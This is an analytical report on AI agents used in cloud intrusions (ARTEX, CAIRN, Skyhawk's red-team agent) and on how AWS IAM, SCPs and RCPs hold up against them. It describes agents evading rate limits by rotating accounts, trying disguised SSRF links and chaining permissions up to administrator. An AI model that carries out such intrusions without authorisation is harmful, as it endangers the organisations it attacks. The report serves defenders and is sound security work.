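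Many unrelated people use ARTEX. The FBI links it to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed personal information on about 67,000 people, and to a compromise of ConnectWise's cloud backup service that gave attackers a route into more than 2,250 customer environments. Nothing suggests that one group was behind these attacks. The outcome of an ARTEX incident therefore depends on the operator's skill, the chosen model and the victim's defences as much as on the program itself, so one incident is a weak guide to the next.

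Much of the activity in the FBI's list would be familiar to anyone who secures cloud accounts. Agents tested what stolen AWS and Azure credentials could do, started machines with powerful roles, and used a victim's trust in a partner's cloud environment to get in. In *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), Cisco Talos expects frameworks of this type to lower the skill an attacker needs, because they link the stages of an intrusion automatically.

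Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* traces CyberStrikeAI, one of several rivals to ARTEX, through eight AWS identities in four accounts over 16 days. Evidently, an agent can send requests very quickly and still spend weeks inside a victim's systems.

### Controls that stopped something

The attacker in Unit 42's ransomware case tried to plant backdoors in the files that the company used to build its cloud infrastructure automatically. Branch protection prevented this, even though the agents had plenty of stolen credentials by then. This code repository setting blocks changes to the main version of the code unless they meet certain conditions, typically another person's approval.

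Branch protection has failed elsewhere. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) describes a criminal group, TeamPCP, that stole developers' tokens from many companies. Some tokens carried administrator rights over repositories, which the group used to remove branch protection and push malicious changes. The obvious explanation for why the setting held in one case but not the other is who could edit it. Unit 42 recommends making branch protection immutable and requiring more than one reviewer.

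The FBI reports that endpoint protection, software that watches a computer for malicious behaviour, also blocked several ARTEX attempts to reach the servers that control a company's Windows network. It adds that ARTEX agents made lists of Windows machines that lacked a particular endpoint sensor. Endpoint protection covers only the machines it is installed on, and agents are well suited to finding unprotected ones.

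The AI company Perplexity described an attack in late October and early November 2026 that is the clearest case of an attacking agent failing completely. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that an agent running on CAIRN, another open-source framework, spent two weeks looking for AWS credentials that would let its operator use expensive AI models. At one point it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It guessed at 28,000 addresses in Perplexity's API and made 3,681 attempts to find files in S3 storage, many of them for files that often contain keys.

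Perplexity's limit on requests per account did little to stop the agent, which switched to a new account whenever it reached the limit. It used more than 40 accounts and about 290 relay addresses. The limit depended on an attacker having few accounts, but this attacker could easily create more.

Perplexity's check on outgoing connections also held every time. Its service fetches web links for users, and the agent tried to make it fetch credentials from the metadata service. When Perplexity blocked the plain address, the agent tried disguised forms of it and links that changed their destination after an initial check. All of them failed because Perplexity checks the real destination when its server connects. This check works however the link is disguised, so the number of attempts hardly matters, whereas a filter that looks only at the link's text has to anticipate every disguise.

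The same operator's attacks on two other companies obtained cloud credentials, so the agent was capable of succeeding, and Perplexity's defences are probably why it failed there. The attack did not test Perplexity's IAM policies, however, because the agent never obtained a credential from the company.

TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* gives similar advice, based on running such frameworks. They succeed by persisting and trying many things, without needing new exploits, so defenders should limit how much automated testing their systems allow. In the Perplexity case, the limit that failed counted requests per account, and an attacker could create more accounts. Limits work better when they apply to something the attacker cannot easily replace.

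The same reasoning favours some of the measures that investigators recommend for cloud accounts. Sygnia recommends allowing access to cloud management only from trusted locations. Brucato and Clark recommend giving a function's role only the rights the function needs, and letting only the people who deploy code change particular functions. An intruder can't get past these restrictions just by trying more often. But none of the investigators reports testing these measures against the same attacker.

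### Do agents find anything new?

Investigators often say that agents exploit familiar weaknesses faster and invent few new ones. Wiz's *Cloud Threats Retrospective 2026* (2026) supports this for 2025. In the publicly documented incidents it covers, intruders most often got in through software vulnerabilities, exposed secrets and misconfigurations. Wiz found that attackers in some cases used AI to speed up established techniques by surveying targets and automating common actions. Mandiant also traces the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures, and does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. The Sysdig, Sygnia and Unit 42 cases all fit that description.

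According to Wiz's review of the first half of 2026, the company brought 60% more significant incidents to customers' attention than in the previous six months. The breakdown suggests that agents don't explain the increase, because about half of it came from supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that other companies install. These attacks rose from about 10% of incidents to 25%. For every 100 incidents in the earlier period, there were 160 in the later one, and supply-chain attacks went from about 10 to 40.

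Many of those attacks spread by themselves. Malicious code in one software package stole developers' credentials, which the attackers then used to compromise the next package. A program can do this without a language model. Some of the stolen tokens still worked when intruders used them weeks later. Wiz believes these intruders belonged to other groups. Long-lived credentials are an old problem, and the intruders didn't need machine speed to exploit them.

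The other cause Wiz gives for the rise is that the number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities it highlighted roughly doubled, which it considers consistent with faster, AI-assisted vulnerability research. This fits less well with the claim that AI finds little that is new. Most new vulnerabilities are examples of known types, so the supply of usable flaws can grow quickly even when there are few new techniques. The distinction makes little practical difference to the owner of the affected software. Defenders also have little time to react. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers exploiting a flaw in a popular web framework within days of its disclosure in late 2025.

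The same applies to configuration mistakes. Each step of the path agents found through AISI's research platform may have been ordinary, but a checklist of known mistakes might not have caught the combination.

The evidence for the claim about speed is uneven. The eight minutes in Sysdig's case and the requests to Perplexity are measurements. The "weeks" that a person would supposedly have needed for the Sygnia and Unit 42 attacks are estimates, and nobody ran the same attack without AI. The estimates are plausible, given how much the agents did in parallel, but they don't justify a precise figure for the speedup.

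Familiar weaknesses explain the known cloud intrusions up to mid-2026 well, but the evidence for later months is thinner. Wiz's half-yearly review ends in June, before ARTEX and the strongest current models appeared. Investigators are also better at recognising techniques they have seen before, so they could miss a new one or mistake it for a familiar one.

### Attacks that never become incidents

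Companies call in investigators when an intruder has succeeded. If a control blocks the first request, usually nobody investigates or writes a report, so published incident reports underrepresent controls that work.

Suppose intruders attack 1,000 accounts, half of which have a certain control. They break into 40% of the accounts without the control (200) and 2% of those with it (10). If the control had done nothing, they would have broken into 200 of the protected accounts too, so it prevented about 190 break-ins. None of those 190 appears in an incident report, though the 10 it failed to stop may well appear.

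The bias can also make a useless control look valuable. In this example, about 95% of the victims lacked the control, which is strong evidence in its favour only because half of all accounts had it. If 95% of all accounts lacked it, the same share of victims would lack it even if it had no effect. Incident reports list what the victims were missing, but seldom include how common the same gap is among companies that weren't breached.

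The published reports are also a selective sample. Most come from companies that sell security products, and a fast attack by AI makes a better story than a slow one by a person. A failed attack becomes public only if the target notices it and chooses to disclose it. Perplexity disclosed one, and credited its own agent product with raising the first alarm.

Refusals inside successful intrusions, such as the roles that Sysdig's intruder could not assume at first, are also a skewed sample. A refusal that ended an attack would have kept the case out of the reports, so the refusals that investigators describe are disproportionately those that an intruder got around or could ignore.

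## Can least-privilege policies withstand an agent that chains permissions?

Least privilege limits what each identity can do directly. It protects less against an agent that uses one identity to control another, because some permissions let their holder do everything a different identity can do. The intruder Sysdig described became an administrator this way, by rewriting a function that ran with an administrator role. To judge whether a policy is safe, a reviewer therefore has to know which other identities its holder can control.

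### From one identity to another

Let P(y) be the set of actions that AWS lets an identity y perform after applying every deny and ceiling. An identity x can become y directly if x can act with y's permissions. It might take on y as a role, change code that runs as y, or issue itself a new key for y. The reach of x is then:

R(x) = ⋃ P(y), taken over x itself and every y that x can become, directly or through others

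An intruder who controls a principal has the union of the principal's own permissions and those of the role it assumes. The principal gives up its own permissions while using the role, but the intruder can keep both credentials and use whichever one works for each request.

A policy review usually compares P(x) with the work that x has to do, but an intruder with x's credential can use all of R(x). The difference can be large, as in this invented account with five identities:

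| Identity | What it can do directly | What it can become | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Read sales figures | Backup, Build | It schedules jobs that run as these two |
| Backup | Copy the database | Nothing else | – |
| Build | Read source code | Deploy | It edits a script that runs as Deploy |
| Deploy | Update the website | Admin | It maintains a repair job that runs as Admin |
| Admin | Everything | Any of the others | It controls the whole account |

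Each identity passes when reviewed on its own. None of the first four has administrator permissions, and each uses its permissions for its work. Deploy's policy allows it to edit the repair job, but someone reading the policy would not see that the job runs as Admin, because only the job's settings show that.

To find the reach of Reports, we follow the links until we find no new identities. Reports can become Backup or Build, Build can become Deploy, and Deploy can become Admin. R(Reports) is therefore everything, even though P(Reports) includes only reading the sales figures. Build and Deploy also reach Admin, but Backup doesn't.

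Removing one link cuts the path, but some removals block more identities than others. If the account's owner stops Reports from scheduling jobs as Build, Reports can no longer reach Admin, but Build and Deploy still can. If the owner instead gives the repair job a narrower role, none of the other four identities can reach Admin. Even then, Reports can copy the database, read the source code and update the website, which is far more than its job requires.

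An agent that holds the Reports credential can look for the chain without seeing this table, by trying one link at a time and checking what it can now do after each step. The attack that agents found on AISI's research platform had five steps, so a chain of three links is unlikely to be too long for an agent to find.

Real accounts are harder to analyse because an identity can sometimes create new links or new identities. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, give an example with two policies that look careful. One lets a department's administrator role manage the department's other roles but explicitly denies it any change to itself. The other lets only a different department's roles read a storage bucket of classified files. The administrator role can still reach the files by creating a role with wider permissions than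 its own and using that role to remove the bucket's policy. IAM enforces both restrictions correctly while they exist. Neither policy gives anyone full access, so a scanner that looks for obviously dangerous wording might not flag either one.

### Lists of known paths

Public research on these links began with lists. In 2018, Rhino Security Labs' *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation* described 21 ways to get from limited permissions to full administrator rights in AWS. It credited earlier work by the security company CyberArk on "shadow admins", identities that don't look like administrators but can make themselves administrators. By 2021, a set of practice exercises covered 31 paths, and in 2025 Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* launched a new public catalogue that started with 65.

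Some of the new entries are close variants of old ones, and specialists already knew of others that nobody had written down, so the growth from 21 paths to 65 doesn't mean that AWS accounts became three times as dangerous. But every open-source tool that Datadog evaluated missed the same 27 of the 65 paths, or 42%. An organisation could run all of those tools, fix everything they reported and still have a publicly documented path open.

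Holding a listed permission is not always enough to escalate. Datadog's example is the permission to change a function's code, the same kind that Sysdig's intruder used. It allows escalation only if the account has a function that runs with a role, and the holder gains only the permissions of that role. Something also has to run the function after the change, though often a schedule or another program already does. A reviewer who sees only the policy therefore cannot tell whether it is harmless or equivalent to administrator rights, because that depends on the account's functions and roles.

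Lists also handle long chains badly, since each entry describes a single move from one identity to another. Graph tools address this problem. NCC Group's *Principal Mapper (pmapper)* (2018) introduced PMapper, which Erik Steringer built to show which users and roles in an account can access one another. It represents identities as points and the routes between them as arrows. *Principal Mapper (PMapper)* says that every query checks the chosen principal and then the others it can pivot to. PMapper in effect estimates R(x), and the accuracy of its estimate depends on the accuracy of its arrows.

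That set was incomplete. In 2021, a researcher tested four open-source tools on the 31 practice paths; the weakest found 14 and the best found 22. Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable*, which reported the comparison, concluded that no tool could find every known path without raising any false alarms.

Graph search has since spread to ordinary security products. The open-source scanner Prowler includes it, and Prowler's *Attack Paths* explains that the graph reveals risks that individual checks cannot detect, such as a role that can raise its own permissions. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) describes a commercial product that evaluates trust policies, permissions boundaries, SCPs and RCPs together before it adds an edge to the graph. Most of this work concerns AWS, and *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) notes that Azure has received little dedicated treatment.

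### TAC and the 219 templates

The most systematic attempt to list how permissions can pass between entities in AWS is *TAC* (Hu and Khurshid, 2023), by a team based mainly at the University of Texas at Austin. The team went through the documentation of more than 14,000 AWS operations to find those that could pass one entity's permissions to another, and grouped them into 219 templates. Each template lists the operations that can pass permissions from one type of entity to another, such as from a group to a user.

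The latest version of the paper, from 2026, sorts the templates into five categories:

| Category | How an identity gains permissions | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Permission request | It asks IAM to grant more permissions | 15 |
| Permission delegation | It gets an intermediary to request the grant | 149 |
| Permission inheritance | It joins or takes on something that already has them | 6 |
| Code execution | It runs code as another identity | 42 |
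| Credential takeover | It creates or resets another identity's credentials | 7 |

Delegation accounts for 149 of the 219 templates, or 68%. In these cases an identity changes something through another AWS service, which then makes the grant. A reviewer who looks only for direct control over IAM would miss them.

TAC, the detection program built on the templates, works in two stages. It first passes permissions along every open flow until nothing changes, which gives the permissions each entity has at the start. It then checks whether the untrusted entity can use any of its permissions to open a closed flow. If it can, TAC opens the flow and passes permissions along again. TAC reports an escalation when the untrusted entity obtains the permission that the program's user wants to protect. In the notation above, TAC computes R(x) on a graph that x can change by opening flows.

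Hu and Khurshid illustrate the method with a simplified version of the 2019 Capital One breach, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. The attacker controlled a rented machine whose role had permission to take on a second role that could read stored data. At first, the machine can't read the data. TAC finds that the machine has a permission that opens the flow from the second role. Once TAC opens that flow, the machine can read the data.

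They compared TAC with three earlier tools: PMapper, the attack toolkit Pacu, which checks for 21 known patterns, and Cloudsplaining, a policy scanner from Salesforce. The table gives the share of escalations each tool missed:

| Test set | Cases | TAC | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated with a language model | 500 | 0% | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| Public practice exercises | 31 | 0% | 29% | 32% | 39% |
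| Real company configurations | 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The results on the public exercises agree with the independent test from 2021, because missing 29% of 31 paths means finding 22. The real configurations matter most to an organisation that relies on such tools. Each contained a path of at least five steps, and all three earlier tools missed both paths. But there were only two configurations, both from one security startup, so they show that such paths exist in working companies but not how common they are.

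TAC's scores of 0% mean only that it found every path of a documented kind. A language model wrote the 500 test cases from AWS documentation and published attack research, and the team checked each one by hand. The team also took TAC's templates from AWS documentation. If an AWS operation passes on permissions in a way that the documentation doesn't describe, the path would probably be missing from both the tool and the tests.

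The percentages for the other tools depend heavily on the mix of tests. According to Hu and Khurshid, PMapper covers none of the paths in three of the five categories, yet it missed only 12% of the generated cases, so most of those cases must have been solvable through the other two categories. PMapper would presumably have missed a much larger share if delegation had been as common in the test set as it is among the templates.

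TAC took at most 40 seconds on the larger of the two real configurations, which had 251 entities and nearly 28,000 connections. Defenders therefore have time to search the whole graph. They can also read the whole configuration, whereas an intruder sees only what its credentials allow.

A second version of TAC suggests that this advantage is limited. It starts with only part of the configuration and queries the customer with yes-or-no questions about who holds which permission, which the customer may decline to answer. With up to 100 questions per case, it found 73% of the generated escalations, using an average of 19 questions for those it found. It found both real ones within 60 questions. An intruder can't query the customer, so these results don't carry over directly, but they show that finding a path requires only a small part of the configuration, so keeping the rest secret is a weak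 defence.

### What automated reasoning can prove

AWS offers its customers an analysis that can prove statements about a policy. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that a system called Zelkova translates policies into logical statements and passes them to automated solvers. To check whether any outsider can read a bucket, for example, a solver looks for an outsider's read request that the policy would allow. It can prove that no such request exists. Testing can't prove this, because even if a thousand outsider requests fail, another might succeed.

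Such a proof holds no matter how many requests an agent sends. AWS also designed the analyser to flag a policy, at the risk of a false alarm, when it cannot fully determine whether the policy lets an outsider in.

The proof's coverage depends on whether the analyser is checking external or internal access. For external access, AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* explains that the analyser treats all sharing within a zone of trust as safe. The customer chooses this zone, which can be the whole organisation, and a chain that runs entirely through roles inside it produces no finding. In June 2025, AWS added an analysis of internal access, which lists the users and roles that can reach selected storage and database resources (AWS, 2025). It considers identity-based and resource-based policies, SCPs, RCPs and permissions boundaries together, so it can catch access that arises only from a combination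 of policies. The customer has to choose the resources in advance, and the analysis doesn't work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

Even a perfect list of the identities that can read a database does not include every identity that can switch to one of them. In the invented account, a list of identities that can copy the database would include Backup and Admin but not Reports, because AWS would refuse a copy request made as Reports. The solver would be right about every request, but anyone with the Reports credential could still copy the database by first switching to an identity on the list.

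Shevrin and Margalit make the same criticism of Zelkova and similar tools, which analyse current policies but not the states an attacker could bring about. They instead use model checking, which describes each AWS action by its effect on the account and searches for a sequence of actions that ends at the attacker's target. Their model includes denies, SCPs and boundaries, which matters because an action can remove permissions as well as add them, whereas TAC's rule for passing permissions along only adds them.

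Shevrin and Margalit tried the method on about 100 pre-production accounts at a large financial institution, each with around 300 identities, policies and other IAM resources. The institution's security team asked 141 questions of the form "can anyone reach this?" and found at least one path for 99 of them. Of these paths, 60% had a single step and only two had five. Many were legitimate, including some single-step paths belonging to people who were supposed to have access. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing.

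The method found one mistake that would be very hard to see by eye. Someone had copied a policy from one account to another without changing the account numbers inside it. Both accounts had a role of the same name, but the policy's explicit deny still pointed to the role in the first account, so it did nothing in the second.

The search found no path for the other 42 questions, but it stopped at ten steps and covered only the actions the researchers had modelled, so it could have missed some. For most targets with several paths, changing one policy was enough to remove most of those paths. The removed paths evidently shared a link, like the repair job in the invented account.

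### What the policies don't contain

Policy analysis cannot detect some links in a permission chain because they depend on what a file or program contains. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) describes a typical cloud chain in which a public storage bucket contains a configuration file, the file contains a long-lived access key, and the key opens a test account that can read production secrets. The policies show who can read the file but not that it contains a key, so someone has to search the files to find this link.

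TAC's credential takeover category doesn't fill this gap because it covers creating or resetting credentials, not finding them. Datadog had not yet added stored credentials to its catalogue because it was unsure whether they belonged there. In practice, they are among the most common links in a chain. The intruders in the Sysdig, Sygnia and Unit 42 cases all found credentials or other secrets in storage or code. Any R(x) calculated from policies alone is therefore a lower bound on the true reach.

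*Thinking in Graphs* proposes a graph of this kind as a memory for AI penetration-testing agents. An agent that keeps its findings in a list can miss that three minor ones form a path, which a search of the graph would return. General coding agents did poorly on Sola Security's benchmark when asked how an attacker could reach an account's most powerful roles. A graph memory is one inexpensive way for both defenders and attackers to improve on that.

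Policy reviews can also miss what an intruder could do with several credentials. Nguyen, Ho and To (2025) point out in *SkyEye* that most tools examine one principal at a time, or several principals separately. If a move needs two permissions and two identities hold one each, an intruder who controls both can make it, but a tool that calculates R(x) and R(y) separately won't find it. Sysdig's intruder used 11 identities. Reviewers have to consider what such a group could do together, and the number of possible groups grows quickly. Ten identities form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500.

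### How close real policies come to least privilege

Much of this danger would disappear if identities held only the permissions they need. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) compared the permissions developers had requested for 789 open-source AWS Lambda applications with the permissions each application needed, based on its source code. Almost half (47.7%) had more than they needed. The average application had about 419 permissions and needed fewer than two.

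The average is so high because wildcards grant every action of a service, or of all services, with a single symbol. Applications had 3.6 times the permissions they needed when each function had its own policy, and 96 times what they needed when all functions shared one.

About 148 of the applications (18.8%) held permissions for privilege escalation that they did not need, which is the most relevant figure for chaining. Not all of these permissions could be exploited, because they also need something to act on, as Datadog's example shows. Code on a public site may also be less carefully secured than code at a bank. But the owners could remove these permissions without affecting the applications, and an agent that took over one of these functions would gain them.

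Deleting unneeded permissions doesn't stop an agent from using needed ones to gain further access. A deployment system has to change running code, for example, and a help desk has to reset passwords. A comparison of permissions with requirements, like Yeboah-Duako and Datta's, would correctly keep both permissions.

### Skyhawk's takeover of a financial firm

Skyhawk Security (2026) reported in June that its AI agent had started from a low-privilege role at a financial services company and taken control of the company's entire AWS organisation in seconds, apparently by chaining permissions. The company had followed best practice in setting up its permissions and roles, and the leading cloud security platform it used had no critical findings outstanding. Skyhawk said there were no software flaws to patch, excessive permissions to remove or misconfigurations to correct.

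The agent combined permissions that were each valid and intentional. *Skyhawk AI Red Team seizes AWS organisation in seconds* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that a conventional attack-graph analysis of the same environment had reassured the security team because it found no route from low privilege to control of the organisation.

Skyhawk sells the agent that it tested. SiliconANGLE's *Skyhawk Security adds agentic AI to validate cloud defenses in real time* (2025) had reported its launch as a product six months earlier. The customer is anonymous, and Expert Insights' *Agentic AI Red Team Takes Control of AWS in Seconds* (2026) notes that nobody could verify the account independently. The announcement also leaves out nearly everything needed to judge the company's policies:

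- what the starting role was allowed to do, and what it was for
- which permissions formed the chain, and how many steps it had
- whether SCPs, RCPs or permissions boundaries were in force, and what they denied
- which attack-graph tool had found nothing, and which kinds of link it knew about
- how many times the agent tried, and with which language model
- whether the company could break the chain afterwards without disrupting anyone's work

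It isn't clear whether the agent took over anything. Skyhawk writes that the agent took control of a production organisation, but also that its product runs simulations against "a digital model of your live cloud environment". If the exercise took place in the model, AWS never received the requests, and the result is only as reliable as the model's copy of IAM. If that copy lacked a single deny statement, the simulation could show an attack path that doesn't exist in the live environment.

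The basic claim is still plausible. TAC's two real configurations also contained long paths that established tools missed, and Hu and Khurshid found them without a language model. Skyhawk says its attack needed no frontier model. This fits the idea that the hard part was having the right set of links, since any program can search a known graph in seconds. The failure of the earlier attack-graph analysis is also less surprising because Skyhawk's agent succeeded by changing roles and permissions along the way. A graph that shows only the links that exist at the start would not include the ones the agent created.

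### Does the case refute least privilege?

Skyhawk concludes that reducing each identity's permissions to what it needs cannot eliminate cloud risk. It cites industry figures, which Expert Insights traces to Google Cloud, showing that identity and access problems play a part in about 83% of cloud attacks. The figures don't support that conclusion because they don't show how many victims had reduced their permissions before the attack.

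The exercise is better support, but what it refutes depends on what least privilege means. If the principle covers only the permissions written in a role's policy, the company may well have followed it and still lost control of the whole organisation. If it also covers the permissions a role can gain by chaining, the company violated it badly, because no low-privilege role needs that much control. AWS's documentation and most tools encourage the first reading because they compare the permissions a role has with the ones it uses, but an intruder's agent is limited only by what it can gain by chaining.

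Skyhawk could object that every permission in the chain was necessary, so there was nothing to remove under either reading. But then each identity, from the starting role to the top of the organisation, must have needed control over the next, which is hard to believe when the starting role has low privileges. More likely, somebody approved at least one link because it was useful and led to an identity that seemed harmless. In the invented account, the repair job has to exist and Deploy has to maintain it, but the job probably doesn't have to run as Admin.

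The objection would hold in some cases. Yeboah-Duako and Datta note that cloud providers introduce finer permissions over time, so customers sometimes have to grant a coarse permission because no finer one exists yet. Some jobs also require power over others. A deployment system that must be able to change code that runs as an administrator is effectively an administrator itself. Trimming its policy can't make it safe, but the owner can protect it as an administrator by limiting who can control it and capping the roles it creates with a permissions boundary.

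Skyhawk's case is therefore best read as evidence against judging identities one at a time. It would count against least privilege itself if the company published the chain and showed that it could not remove any link.

### A refusal and the changing graph

A permission policy guarantees that a refused request will stay refused as long as the policies and circumstances don't change, but only for one identity and one action. The agent may still be able to get the same result by acting as another identity, depending on how the other identities and permissions are connected, and other people keep changing those connections.

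Suppose Backup, the one harmless identity in the invented account, is allowed to edit its own copying job. The job runs as Backup, so editing it gives Backup no new permissions. A developer later switches the job to run as Deploy so that it can also update a page on the website. By editing the job, Backup can now act as Deploy, and through Deploy it can act as Admin. Backup's policy hasn't changed since it passed review, and AWS would still refuse any administrator action that Backup requested under its own identity.

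The provider can also change the graph. In December 2021, according to Yeboah-Duako and Datta, AWS accidentally added permission to read stored files to a policy it maintains for its own support service, when it had meant to give access only to descriptions of the files. Customers who use provider-maintained policies receive such changes automatically. New services also add links that earlier reviews could not have looked for. Datadog Security Labs' *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos* reports that in 2026 a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust published several escalation paths through AWS's service for hosting AI agents.

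Even automated scans can be too slow for a graph that changes with every deployment. AWS's internal access analysis runs daily, and its external analysis can take up to 30 minutes after a policy changes, or up to 24 hours after a change to an RCP. An agent that already has a credential and keeps checking could find a new link before the next scan does. Hu and Khurshid recommend running TAC on each proposed change before it takes effect, to prevent new paths from opening. This is practical because TAC takes 40 seconds on a company-sized configuration. It would have caught the developer's change to the copying job, but it would not catch a key that the same developer left in a file.

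## Do organisation-wide deny rules hold when account policies fail?

A service control policy (SCP) that denies an action is the AWS control most likely to hold once an agent gets past an account's own policies. An administrator of a member account can rewrite nearly every role and policy there, but cannot edit an SCP, because it belongs to the organisation above the account. SCPs still fail, usually because they omit an action, exempt a role that an intruder can reach, or depend on a compromised management account.

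### A ban on switching off logging

Suppose a company attaches a service control policy (SCP) to all its member accounts that forbids switching off CloudTrail, the AWS activity log. An agent steals a developer's credential in one account and chains permissions until it is an administrator. Its own policy now allows every action, but AWS permits only those that the SCP also allows. The agent can therefore copy data, delete machines and create users, but it can't switch off CloudTrail.

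Granting itself another permission doesn't help the agent, because a deny overrides any number of allows. Switching identities doesn't help either, provided that every chain of switches stays within accounts under the SCP. AWS denies the forbidden action to every identity in those accounts that the agent can switch to, so the agent's reach R(x) doesn't include that action, however long the chain. The company therefore doesn't have to find the chains in advance.

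An SCP is also stronger than a deny rule inside an agent's tools because AWS enforces it on its own systems. AWS (2026) fixed a flaw in one of its agent tool servers that could let operations run even when the server's policy denied them. The IAM permissions on the agent's credential still applied.

An account administrator may be able to escape organisation-wide deny rules by taking the account out of the organisation. AWS warns that attackers who compromise a member account can do this, and that it disables every organisation-level control. An SCP that forbids accounts to leave prevents it. According to AWS's *Best practices for the management account*, organisations that customers create in the web console after 10 July 2026 get this SCP automatically. Everyone else has to add it, so older organisations may lack it even if their other deny rules are excellent.

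### Outsiders and AWS's own services

SCPs don't limit users or roles in the management account. They also don't limit service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf. Only the linked service can take on such a role, so this exemption is a smaller risk. AWS confirms that SCPs do apply to delegated administrators, the member accounts that run a service for the whole organisation.

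Service control policies (SCPs) don't limit outsiders, so an agent that has become an administrator could rewrite a storage bucket's policy to admit an outside account. A resource control policy (RCP) can block that access, usually by denying requests from principals outside the organisation, whatever the bucket's policy allows.

RCPs work only for some services. Native's *AWS RCP Support by Service* counted 44 entries on AWS's list in August 2026, up from five when RCPs launched in November 2024. The European edition of AWS's guide now lists 62. They include:

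- the storage service S3 and the database DynamoDB
- Secrets Manager and the key service KMS
- the Security Token Service, which issues temporary credentials
- CloudWatch Logs and the container registry ECR

Neither list includes Lambda functions, the database service RDS, the messaging service SNS, API Gateway or Bedrock. If a Lambda function's own policy allows access to outsiders, no organisation-level rule on the resource can override it. Native adds that when AWS extends RCPs to another service, existing rules that name only S3 actions won't cover it.

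RCPs have similar exemptions to SCPs, in that they don't protect resources in the management account or restrict service-linked roles. They also don't apply to the encryption keys that AWS creates and manages for its customers.

AWS limits how much a company can write in either kind of policy:

| Limit | SCPs | RCPs |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one policy | 10,240 characters | 5,120 characters |
| Policies attached directly to the root, to one group of accounts or to one account | 10 | 5, including a default that customers can't remove |
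| Policies in the whole organisation | 10,000 | 2,000 |

AWS (2026) doubled the first two SCP limits in May. Policies that an account inherits don't count towards its own limit. A company can attach ten SCPs to the root, ten to each of up to five levels of groups above an account, and ten to the account itself, so up to 70 could apply to that account. Rules for the whole company have less room because they must all fit into the ten SCPs at the root.

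### Denying an action without preventing the result

A company usually wants to prevent a result, but an SCP denies actions, and many different actions can lead to the same result. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* describes SCPs that AWS itself applies in a product now in limited release. One of them denies 23 actions in ten services to stop a project near its spending limit from creating or starting databases. Ten of those actions belong to RDS alone: two create a database, six restore one from a copy and two start a stopped one. A rule that denied only the two create actions would look right to most reviewers, but it would still allow a new database through any of the six restore actions.

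A complete list of denied actions can become incomplete when AWS adds new permissions. Sonrai Security's *Enforcing AI Governance Across AWS Organizations* points out that AWS now has two families of permissions for running AI models, where it used to have one. An SCP that denies only the older family doesn't cover requests that use the newer one. It no longer works as intended, even though nobody has edited it.

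An agent that tries many actions may well find such an omission, much as Zealot found it could export data it wasn't allowed to read.

An SCP can instead list the actions it allows and block everything else, including actions that AWS introduces later. Developers then can't use a new service until someone updates the list, which many companies find too restrictive. AWS (2025) made allow lists more precise by letting them include conditions and individual resources.

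In rare cases, AWS fails to enforce an SCP that names the right action. Sonrai Security's *Cracks in the Bedrock* describes a deny on a new Bedrock permission that had no effect when the caller used one type of long-lived key. AWS has since closed the gap, which Aviatrix, another security company, dates from 4 December 2025 to 26 January 2026. Aviatrix also reports AWS's statement that no customers were affected. An SCP therefore depends on AWS applying it correctly to each new feature, so a deny on a recently launched service is worth testing before anyone relies on it.

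### Why exemptions grow

Longer and broader deny rules leave fewer gaps, but they stop legitimate work. AWS strongly advises against attaching an SCP to the root of an organisation without thorough testing, because the SCP can lock people out of services they need. One of AWS's own SCPs, which restricts what projects can do in a particular US region, has more than 90 exceptions. These exceptions include everything in IAM, because AWS runs some worldwide services from that region.

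Broad RCPs can damage other security controls. According to Native, when most teams first restrict S3 to members of their organisation, they also stop CloudTrail from accessing its storage bucket, because AWS services, unlike users and roles, carry no organisation identifier. The team has to add an exception for AWS services that act on behalf of the organisation's accounts.

Other exemptions are for people. Sonrai's examples are security staff who need to check that nobody is using a forbidden service, and emergency accounts that must work when everything else is locked. Native mentions outside monitoring companies. Exemptions are so common that AWS (2024) made them an option in its ready-made controls. Each one usually has a good reason, and removing it later might break something, so the list tends to grow.

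Exempting a role from an SCP makes the ban depend on account policies again, which the SCP was meant to avoid. The ban would otherwise hold however the account's identities are connected, but now it holds only if the agent can't reach the exempted role. That depends on trust policies and permissions inside the account, which an agent that has become an administrator can normally rewrite. The exempted role is then the most valuable one in the account, even if its own permissions look modest.

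One of AWS's managed SCPs avoids this. It forbids creating or changing roles in a protected group and exempts only one role, which AWS manages. The exempted role belongs to the group, so an account administrator can't change its trust policy or create a new role that matches the exemption. A company that exempts its own roles can protect them in the same way, but it has to do so in every account that contains one.

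### When an intruder has the management account

SCPs don't protect the management account, and an intruder with enough permissions there can change or remove them for every other account. If someone turns off SCPs for the organisation, AWS detaches all of them at once. Turning them back on doesn't restore the attachments.

Datadog Security Labs describes the leak of a long-lived access key for a user in a management account. Within 150 minutes, Datadog saw attempts to misuse the key from five network addresses. The intruders created several users and gave them administrator permissions. They also set up a function that could create more users on request from outside, so they could have returned after the company revoked the key.

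They then used the account's power over the whole organisation to create a user in AWS's central sign-in service, which manages access to all the accounts. They changed the settings so that this user could sign in with only a password. They also disconnected six AWS services from the organisation, including IAM Access Analyzer, for reasons Datadog couldn't determine.

Datadog doesn't mention an AI agent or report that the intruders touched any SCPs. But the case shows that SCPs can be irrelevant to a serious intrusion. Even an SCP that banned creating users in every member account would not have stopped these intruders from creating them in the management account. An agent with the same key would have had the same freedom, and could have searched much faster for ways to use it.

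Skyhawk claims that its agent took control of a customer's entire organisation. That would presumably also have involved the management account, or a role with power over it. If so, SCPs on the member accounts might not have helped unless they blocked an earlier step.

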